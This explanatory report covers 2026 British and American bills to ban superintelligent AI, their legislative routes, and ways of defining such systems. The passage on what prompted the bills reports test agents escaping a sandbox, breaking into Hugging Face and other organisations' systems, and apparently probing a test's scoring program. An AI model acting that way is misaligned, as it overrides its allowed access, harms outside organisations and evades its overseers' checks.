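# National laws on superintelligent AI and how they spread between countries

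## What would a law on superintelligent AI govern, and does any country have one?

The House of Lords Library broadly defines artificial intelligence (AI) as computer systems that do work normally requiring human intelligence. Superintelligence, which is still hypothetical, is AI that exceeds human performance across most intellectual tasks. In September 2026, members of the British and American legislatures introduced bills to ban anyone from building it. Neither bill has passed, and as of early December 2026 no country appears to have a law in force that names superintelligence.

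A law to prevent superintelligence would mostly govern the AI industry as it is now, because there is no finished superintelligent system to inspect or seize. It could regulate only the people and companies whose work might lead to one: those who train very large models, supply specialised chips, improve particular AI skills such as hacking, or use AI to do AI research. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence and drafted the British bill, calls these activities precursors. The draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* devotes much more space to precursors than to superintelligence itself.

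Such a law would most affect companies that make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Which models qualify changes every few months, so lawmakers usually define them by training compute. A developer trains a model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models estimates it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of pieces of text in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion pieces of text would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just over the limit, or compute threshold, of 10^25 that The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports for the American House bill. Drafters like compute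 thresholds because a company can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists.

In September 2026 President Trump announced "super intelligence" as the new name for artificial intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The US counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In such titles the term seems to mean AI in general, so an American rule with "super intelligence" in its heading may have nothing to do with machines that outperform people.

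### Statutes, regulations, executive orders and treaties

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and both Britain and the United States need one to create a serious new crime. A regulation fills in the detail under a power that a statute gives to a minister or an agency. ControlAI's draft would oblige the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, to specify compute as a "precursor resource" by regulation, which leaves the exact description to the minister. The American House bill puts the figure of 10^25 in the statute itself and lets the head of a new department adjust it every year.

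An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can revoke it just as easily. Trump has used the form to set up a voluntary process in which developers share models with the government before release, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes, and to rule out mandatory licensing of new models, which The Standard traces to Executive Order 14409. (Licensing makes an activity unlawful until a public authority has approved it.)

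A government can regulate AI without a statute, as China does. Its main framework for AI is a set of interim measures on generative AI from August 2023. *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a survey by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the international organisation of national parliaments, describes these measures as an administrative guideline that several agencies issued jointly, not a formal legislative act.

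A treaty binds the states that join it, but each state normally has to pass a statute to carry it out before anyone can be imprisoned for breaking its rules. The sponsors of the British and American bills on superintelligence propose to pass national laws first and then seek international agreements. The British bill would require the government to seek an agreement on a global ban, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, and the American bill would direct the United States to pursue agreements of the same kind.

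### What prompted the bills

The sponsors fear systems that people could not control or stop. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the British bill, told the Commons that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". AISI is more cautious. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs at a hearing that AISI believes, but is not certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

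Prominent people called for a prohibition a year before the bills. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is about thirty words long. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; Prince Harry; Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice; and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people later signed it.

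That mix of names showed that the idea had support well beyond AI research and across party lines. But the text doesn't say who would certify a scientific consensus or how to measure public buy-in, and a court would need both to apply it as law. The American bill avoids this problem by making its ban on superintelligence permanent.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills, an incident that sponsors could cite. The models were running as agents, meaning that they carried out long tasks on computers without step-by-step instructions. They reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that they had also accessed four other publicly available services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent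 AI*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test's scoring program operated.

The disclosure led Anthropic, another frontier developer, to review its own tests. It found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner that left the models with internet access, not to a deliberate attempt to escape. Meta reported a case of its own, also after a faulty test setup. The office of Senator Bernie Sanders, who sponsored the American bill in the Senate, cited the incidents at all three companies as the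 reason for legislating.

These incidents support only part of the sponsors' case, because nobody has shown that any of the models was superintelligent, and at least two of the three companies had left a security gap by mistake. In the OpenAI case, the delay in discovery is more troubling than the break-in. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were probably responsible to 20 July. OpenAI therefore did not know for about a week what its systems had done, and a ban on dangerous systems depends on somebody noticing them.

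### The proposals in order of date

British parliamentarians had raised the subject well before the bill. When asked in autumn 2025 what powers the government was considering over superintelligent AI, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that the possibility of such AI should be taken seriously and that existing rules already applied to AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On 29 January 2026 the House of Lords debated whether the government would propose an international moratorium. Another proposal from Sobel, an amendment to a cyber security bill, would have let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI, which worked on the amendment with him, wrote in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it could contain the first definition of superintelligence in any law.

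On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an MP outside the government a short slot to argue for a new law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported the same day that the government had declined to support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Burnham asking him to back the bill. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, gave 13 November as the date for the second reading, when MPs debate a bill's principle.

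On 19 November the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake opened a general debate in the Commons on the risks of advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described it as the chamber's first debate on regulating such systems. If so, Sobel's bill got no real debate on the 13th.

The American proposal came two weeks after the British one. Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Representative Greg Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day. The bill would ban superintelligence with no end date, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was running and had written safety rules. Both versions went to committee, and they will have to be reintroduced if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027. Representative Yassamin Ansari,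 a Democrat and one of the original sponsors, has urged her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda "on day 1".

Burnham meanwhile moved closer to the sponsors' view of the problem without adopting their solution. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was nearing the point where it could build better versions of itself with little or no human involvement. He wants the G20, the group of the largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI in November 2027, under Britain's presidency. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails, which concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI as a force for good, but do not include a ban on superintelligence.

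### Whether any such law is in force

The evidence that no country has such a law is good for the two countries with bills, the United States and Britain, and weaker for other countries. The Standard reports that neither American bill has become law. In Britain, Sobel's bill lacks government support, and when peers proposed emergency shutdown powers like those in his earlier amendment, the government publicly rejected them.

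Elsewhere, the Inter-Parliamentary Union tracks AI initiatives in 68 countries. Its alphabetical entries from Algeria to Cyprus, including Australia, Brazil, Canada and China, describe laws and bills on deepfakes, identity fraud, child protection and high-risk uses of AI, but none that names superintelligence. But the survey's May 2026 update predates both September bills, and ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. In Canada, a witness before a House of Commons committee urged the country to prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil and start negotiating an international prohibition, but there was no accompanying bill.

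Some laws already in force would apply to a superintelligent system because it would be a very large AI model. The European Union's AI Act, in effect since August 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose models and adds further duties for models that took more than 10^25 operations to train. A developer who offered a superintelligence of that size in Europe would owe those duties, but the Act does not ban a system for being superintelligent.

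Laws on frontier models and laws aimed at superintelligence can therefore cover different systems. A compute threshold covers large models that are harmless and misses dangerous ones trained with compute below the threshold. A definition based on what a system could do to people or governments avoids both errors in principle, but someone has to establish that a system has the capability or, preferably, that it will develop it. The American bill uses both methods, with a compute threshold for the pause and a capability definition for the ban.

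Britain has no statute on frontier AI either. AISI relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily, according to *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the Society for Computers & Law's account of a report by the Commons business committee. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with a regulator that could pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment. Such a regulator could stop a project that was heading toward superintelligence, even if the law didn't mention superintelligence.

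A law of either kind could spread to other countries through policy diffusion, in which one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. The two September bills are not yet an example. Neither country has adopted such a law, and the bills may resemble each other only because their sponsors were reacting to the same incidents that summer.

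## By what routes could such a law be passed?

The British and American bills of September 2026 face different obstacles. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law it wants, so Sobel's bill has little chance unless ministers adopt it. In the United States, a bill needs the approval of both chambers of Congress and the president, or enough votes in Congress to override his veto, and President Trump opposes controls on AI. The European Union usually takes years to pass a major law. Chinese agencies can issue binding rules within months, but only the national legislature can make building superintelligence a crime.

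### Government bills and private members' bills in Britain

Every British bill goes through the same stages. First reading is only an announcement. At second reading MPs debate and vote on the principle, then examine the text in committee and in two further stages. The House of Lords repeats the sequence, and the monarch's assent, a formality, makes the bill law.

Government bills have a large advantage in time because ministers control most of the Commons timetable and can bring a bill back on as many days as it needs. Private members' bills, which come from MPs outside the government, normally share thirteen Fridays in each session, the parliamentary year. MPs who win a ballot at the start of the session get first call on those Fridays. The Conservative MP Damian Hinds has a ballot place for a bill on software that accesses online material, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Online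 Software (Access and Transparency) Bill* (2026). Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule instead, which gave him a speech and a first reading but no priority. When Friday's debates end at 2.30 pm, any bill that MPs have not reached can go forward only if nobody objects, so a single objection from a government whip can stop it.

MPs seem not to have debated Sobel's bill on Friday 13 November, the day set for it, and the bill will lapse if it is still waiting when the session ends. According to *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, a law firm commentary on Mondaq, it was unlikely to get much further without government backing. Private members' bills are often used to raise awareness of an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and Sobel's has done that.

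The letter to Burnham from more than 70 MPs and peers shows that support crosses party lines. According to Stan, the signatories include the left-wing Labour MP John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, the former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The signatories also want Burnham to use Britain's G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing". But peers cannot vote in the Commons, and even if every signatory were an MP, they would make up about a ninth of its 650 members.

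The government had rejected the bill three days before the letter, saying a ban was not the "right approach", Figueiredo reported. Lord Wood of Anfield described the government's preferred approach on 28 September in a written answer to Goldsmith, published by UK Parliament. Existing regulators would supervise most AI systems at the point of use, so a financial regulator, for example, would oversee AI in banks. That approach is poorly suited to this summer's incidents, because the models broke into other organisations' systems while their developers were still testing them.

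Ministers accept much of the sponsors' evidence. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister's statement to Parliament on the day before Sobel's speech, reported that the length of hacking tasks frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. It also acknowledged that agents had taken consequential actions that their operators did not intend. Burnham has since set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The committee could in principle agree on a government bill, which would remove the problem of time.

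Supporters can also try to amend a bill that the government already wants. The Lords amendments on emergency shutdown powers, for example, were to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under cyber security rules. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office rejected them, saying that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people developing or misusing systems elsewhere. Peers can still vote such a clause into the bill, but the government usually uses its Commons majority to remove it. The two Houses then send the bill back and forth until one gives way. This happened over AI and copyright with the Data (Use and Access) Bill, and peers won commitments to publish reports but not the rules they wanted.

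The government is also preparing its own AI-related legislation. In July a minister told the Lords that a "regulation for growth Bill" was coming, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Legislation* (2026). The bill's declared aim is to help Britain gain from AI, so it is unlikely to include a ban, although MPs could try to amend this bill too.

### Committee, filibuster and veto in the United States

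Most American bills never leave committee. A committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing or a vote on a bill, and doesn't have to hold either. The Standard reports that the Sanders–Casar bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform in the House and to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation in the Senate. Republicans chair both until January. A majority of the House, 218 members, can sign a petition to force a bill out of committee, but this seldom works.

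Each Congress lasts two years, and the 119th ends on 3 January 2027. Once Sanders and Casar reintroduce their lapsed bill in the 120th, it will get new numbers and start again in committee. Starting again may help them, because Democrats will choose the committee chairs, but it may also set off a fight over which committee handles AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own powers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

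A bill that leaves committee needs a simple majority in the House. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster it by keeping debate open indefinitely, unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to close debate. A procedure called reconciliation lets budget bills avoid the filibuster, but it excludes measures whose main purpose is not budgetary, such as creating a new crime. If the president vetoes the bill, Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

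The midterm elections of November 2026 brought Democrats closer to all of these numbers. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues counted at least 259 Democrats and 173 Republicans in the next House, leaving three of the 435 seats unassigned. The Senate will divide 56 to 44 in the Democrats' favor. Hanson (2026), in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, notes that the 56 include two independents who sit with the Democrats (one is Sanders). Alaska's Senate race was the last to be settled, and the state planned to certify the result on 25 November.

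| Step | Votes needed if all vote | Democratic seats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 41 to spare |
| Close debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 short |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 short |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 short |

If Democrats took all three remaining House seats, they would still be 28 short of an override.

These differences would predict the outcome only if every Democrat supported a ban and every Republican opposed it, and votes on AI have not followed party lines that closely. In July 2025, the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, names the Republicans Josh Hawley and John Kennedy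 among the senators pressing for action on AI. He cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. Wiblin, who favours much stricter rules, thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate.

However, support for safety rules is a weak predictor of support for a ban. The sponsors come from the left of the Democratic coalition, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. When they unveiled the bill, the Alliance for Secure AI, which also campaigns on the risks of superintelligence, praised them for raising the subject but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that a researcher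 on OpenAI's safety team endorsed the bill. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in measures ranging from kill switches to a superintelligence ban, but considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. Neither chamber has voted on a ban, so nobody knows how many Democrats would support one.

In September Pinsent Masons thought the American bill was unlikely to win much support because it conflicted with the agenda of the administration and the Republican majority in Congress. Republicans are about to lose that majority, but Trump remains president. Shortly before the election he said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Democrats won Congress, though he added that "at some point we'll probably make deals", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress, ushering in a new era* (2026).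 Wiblin expects that, at today's level of concern, sponsors could assemble the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto only by weakening the rules until they were of little use. He thinks stronger rules would first require another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack.

### Attaching a measure to a bill that must pass

Congress could attach such a law to a bill it has to pass every year, such as one of the twelve that fund the government or the one that authorises defence spending. A president who vetoes one of these bills over a single clause risks a government shutdown or a delay to military programmes, so party leaders use them to trade concessions. In April 2024, Congress included in a foreign aid package a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or lose access to the American market. President Biden signed it 50 days after members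 introduced the original bill in the House.

The method suits AI measures that already have support in both parties. Lau and colleagues describe a push to include tighter controls on chip exports in this year's defence bill. Wiblin suggests using such a deal to fund the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the Center receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

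A ban on superintelligence would be much harder to attach to a funding or defence bill. Congressional leaders would have to put the government's funding at risk for it, and Trump has shown that he will veto a defence bill, as he did in December 2020. Congress overrode that veto by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, but members of both parties had many reasons to want the bill. Such a bill could lose the votes it needed if it included a clause forbidding the largest AI companies to train new models. Measures in annual funding bills also tend to expire with the funding, so Congress might have to renew the ban every year.

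### State laws and the threat of preemption

State legislatures can act without waiting for Congress. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that opposes many of these laws, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more states, and Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. Wiblin wants California, where several of the main developers are headquartered, to act as a stopgap.

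State bills often fail in the legislature or to a governor's veto. In Utah, Republican representative Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety protocols and incident reports earlier this year but plans to bring it back, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law after CCIA had asked him to veto it. States can also weaken laws they have already passed, as Colorado did in May 2026 when it replaced its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department.

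The largest threat to state law is preemption, in which national law displaces state law on the same matter. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme, so Congress can preempt the states by statute. The Trump administration has tried to get a similar result without a statute. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly displace a law like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has this power (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Courts have not yet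 clearly tested that argument.

Congress may settle the matter first. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would preempt certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

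A state ban on superintelligence does not clearly fall into any of those areas, so it might survive, although a developer would surely argue in court that a ban is the heaviest possible duty. On 19 November Trahan proposed a change called "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal act would stand and weaker ones would be overridden. She has not yet released the full text, and somebody would have to decide which laws count as more protective.

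### What Executive Order 14409 permits and rules out

The president can also act under powers that Congress has already granted. Trump's main order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, relies on voluntary cooperation from developers. A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies, using secret tests of hacking ability. A model would not qualify because of other dangerous abilities, such as skill at designing pathogens.

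Section 3(c) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that "nothing in this section" authorises a mandatory requirement for licences, permits or advance clearance. Officials therefore cannot use the order as their authority for a licensing scheme, but Congress can still create one by statute. The Standard's description of the order as ruling out mandatory licensing is too broad.

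The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary scheme fails if a major developer declines to take part. It reports that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking skills. The government can evidently halt a particular model without a new AI statute, whatever the order says about cooperation.

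A general ban by executive action would be harder to defend. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report training runs above 10^26 operations, a light duty compared with a prohibition. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of great economic importance. An agency that forbade frontier training under an old statute would probably lose on that principle.

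### The European Union

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can normally propose an EU law. The European Parliament can ask for a proposal, but the Commission may refuse if it gives reasons. Parliament and the Council, where the 27 national governments vote, must then agree on the same text. Approval in the Council usually requires 55% of the governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A ban on superintelligence would therefore fail if the Commission declined to propose it, or if four or more governments representing over 35% of the population did not vote for it in the Council.

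The Commission can change some details faster through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under a power in an existing law. The AI Act lets it amend the threshold of 10^25 operations at which general-purpose models face extra duties. A delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by three months. The Commission could use a delegated act to bring more models under the extra duties, but adding superintelligence to the Act's list of prohibited practices would take a full legislative procedure.

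A single EU member state has limited freedom to pass such a law before the others. The AI Act sets common rules for the whole EU market, and its preamble says that national governments may not restrict the development or use of AI systems unless the Act allows them to. Member states remain responsible for their own national security, so a government could try to defend a ban on that ground, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept the argument.

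### China

In China, the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass national laws. Below them, the State Council, which is the central government, issues administrative regulations, and ministries and agencies issue measures within their own fields. The agencies have written most of the rules on AI, including the 2023 measures on generative AI. They can issue measures without a vote in the legislature and revise them when the technology changes.

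Chinese agencies, however, can impose only warnings and limited fines. China's Legislation Law reserves crimes and imprisonment for national laws, so a Chinese bill with prison terms like those in the American one would have to go through the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee. Bills there are seldom voted down. They are much more likely to stall earlier, when the leadership leaves them off the legislative plan or lets a draft wait.

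### Speed, durability and repeal

| Route | An example of its speed | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| British government bill | One day for an emergency law on the steel industry (April 2025) | Any later Parliament, by simple majority |
| Act of Congress | 50 days for the TikTok law | A later Congress, subject to the same filibuster and veto |
| US executive order | In force on signature | The president or a successor, at once |
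| US state law | Often one legislative session | The state's legislature, or Congress through preemption |
| EU regulation | Just over three years for the AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal |
| EU delegated act | Three to six months after adoption | The Commission, by another delegated act |
| Chinese agency measures | Four months for the generative AI measures, from public draft to entry into force | The agencies that issued them |

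Governments have passed laws fastest when they had already made up their minds. A serious accident could lead a government to make up its mind about AI. Wiblin expects "ban superintelligence" to become the slogan after one, and he urges people to draft good legislation beforehand, because legislators new to the subject would have only days or weeks to choose a text. A law passed in such a hurry might be badly designed, and in the United States it would be hard to fix because any correction would need the same majorities as the original.

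Those majorities also protect a law from repeal. A British ban with no end date would last only until a government with a majority wanted to repeal it, whereas an American one could survive several changes of power. Executive orders are the easiest to undo. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

A president who opposes a statute can weaken it by not enforcing it. The TikTok law took effect on 19 January 2025, and the next day Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days, a delay he later extended several times. If Congress overrode his veto of a superintelligence ban, the same department would decide whether to prosecute anyone who broke it.

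## How can a statute define a system that does not yet exist?

A statute against building superintelligence would have to tell developers what they must not build. Legislators have done something similar with drugs. Chemists were inventing new recreational drugs faster than the British government could add them to its list of illegal ones, so Parliament passed the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which covers any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect" in a person who consumes it. The wording was so broad that Parliament had to exempt alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and food. But police can have a seized powder tested in a laboratory, whereas a law against building superintelligence has to apply before there is a system to test.

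Drafters have tried to define superintelligent AI by comparing it with human minds, describing the power it would have over a state, measuring its training compute, and listing precursors that suggest it is close. A definition can fail by covering harmless systems or missing dangerous ones, and it is of little use if a court can apply it only after someone has built the system.

### Comparison with human cognition

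The American bill compares AI with people, and its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, appear to have raised the threshold between announcing the bill on 3 September 2026 and introducing it three weeks later. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives the first version. *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, in the Orlando Advocate, reprints their 23 September release, which describes the bill as introduced.

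| Element | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with people | "match or exceed" | "exceeds" |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Systems one step short | Covered if someone could "easily" modify them to qualify | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | Able to plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity" | Able to "destroy or disempower humanity" |
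| Example of disempowerment | "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" | "overthrowing the federal government" |

A press release only paraphrases a bill, and a court would apply the bill's own words. But the Associated Press received the bill before its release, and the AP's report in the Los Angeles Times also uses "exceeds" rather than "match".

Dropping "match" narrows the ban considerably. AI that equals human reasoning is usually called artificial general intelligence, and Roll Call describes superintelligence as a step beyond it. The summary would have banned both permanently. It might even have covered products already on sale, because a prosecutor could argue that a chatbot matches an ordinary person at "a broad range" of tasks, such as translation, exam questions and basic programming. The full text was not yet public, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent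 AI* (2026) noted, so companies had only the summary to go by.

The later wording still doesn't specify which humans a system is compared with. A system could be better than the average adult at law and medicine but worse than a good lawyer or doctor. There is also no agreed list of domains. Suppose an expert witness divides human thought into ten domains and finds that a system exceeds people in six, which is most of them. If a second witness splits one of the other four domains into five, the same system exceeds people in only six of fourteen, which is less than half, so it is lawful.

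The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate, has a narrower definition of superintelligence. The bill would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Its definition also includes systems that merely match people across most domains, but only if they can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals and might be able to modify themselves in ways that escape human control. A chatbot that can do neither would fall outside it. The disadvantage is that a developer could avoid the definition by leaving out one element.

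The main objection to the Sanders–Casar wording is that it would ban useful general-purpose AI because of its ability, whether or not it was dangerous. A system that exceeded people in most fields would be illegal even if it only looked for new medicines under close supervision. The sponsors' stated aim is narrower. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the bill as a way to stop companies "building machines humans cannot control", but the first half of the definition does not mention control.

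Casar replied, according to Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of possible "medical breakthroughs". Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* likewise concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. This is a good answer for specialised medical software and most current products, but not for a future system that is both general and useful. For such a system, the sponsors rely on a different argument. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products. By this reasoning, if nobody can show that a superintelligent system is safe, the definition is deliberately broad enough to cover all such systems, including useful ones.

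The comparison with people would also miss a system that was mediocre at most things but very good at making weapons. The alternative test, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, is meant to cover such a system. Removing "undermining" from that test probably excludes systems that only spread political falsehoods, because they might undermine a government but would seldom overthrow one.

Neither test is easy to apply to an unfinished project. Developers build models in stages, and a model that fails at long tasks may succeed after a few more weeks of training or with the right software tools. The summary's phrase about easy modification would have covered a developer who stopped just short of the legal threshold. If the introduced bill lacks such a phrase, prosecutors would have to prove what the next stage would have produced.

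### Power over the state

Clause 3 of the British bill, in the draft that ControlAI published, defines superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). The definition does not mention the system's intelligence. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped to write the bill, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*.

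This definition avoids the argument about which humans to compare a system with. It would exclude a system that was brilliant at mathematics but posed no threat to the state, and include one with few skills if it could disable the army's communications.

Clause 3 may still cover systems that nobody would call superintelligent. It does not require the system to act on its own, so a tool that a hostile government used to cripple police networks could qualify. The draft also defines AI broadly, to include any system that adapts its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. A sufficiently destructive computer virus that adapted to each network it entered might meet both definitions. Sobel's earlier amendment on emergency shutdowns used a narrower definition, which ControlAI describes as covering systems that could "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight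 and upset international stability. A prosecutor would presumably have to prove all three, and the last would be especially hard to prove.

The list of authorities also omits Parliament, the courts, the Bank of England and the companies that run the electricity grid. A system that could paralyse the banks would qualify only if it could also defeat or sidestep one of the listed bodies, and one that threatened only other countries would not qualify.

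The definition's scope depends on how a court reads the word "can". A model on an isolated computer cannot subvert anyone, but it might be able to with an internet connection and money. If a court looked only at present circumstances, a developer could lawfully train an extremely dangerous model as long as it stayed isolated. If the court considered what the model could do in any circumstances, many more systems would be illegal, including some that their developers had taken great care to contain.

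Nobody could safely test whether even a finished system would defeat the armed forces. Experts could test part of this, for example by asking the system to break into a copy of a military network, but a jury would have to infer the rest. The jury would have even less evidence if the system were unfinished.

### Compute thresholds and how they age

Training compute is much easier to prove. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces of training text, or tokens, would take:

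6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was about this size. The total is above the 10^25 threshold reported for the American House bill but below the 10^26 threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Hawley's bill also sets its compute threshold at 10^26, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. A model of this size could therefore fall under the House bill but not the other two.

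An inspector can check a developer's figures against records of how many chips it used and for how long, but the statute still has to define which operations count. Many recent models send each token through only a fraction of their parameters, and the formula counts only that fraction. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, training it would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. A developer might also train a model with 6 × 10^24 operations and later improve it with another 6 × 10^24. Each run is below 10^25, so whether the model crosses that threshold depends on whether the statute adds the runs together.

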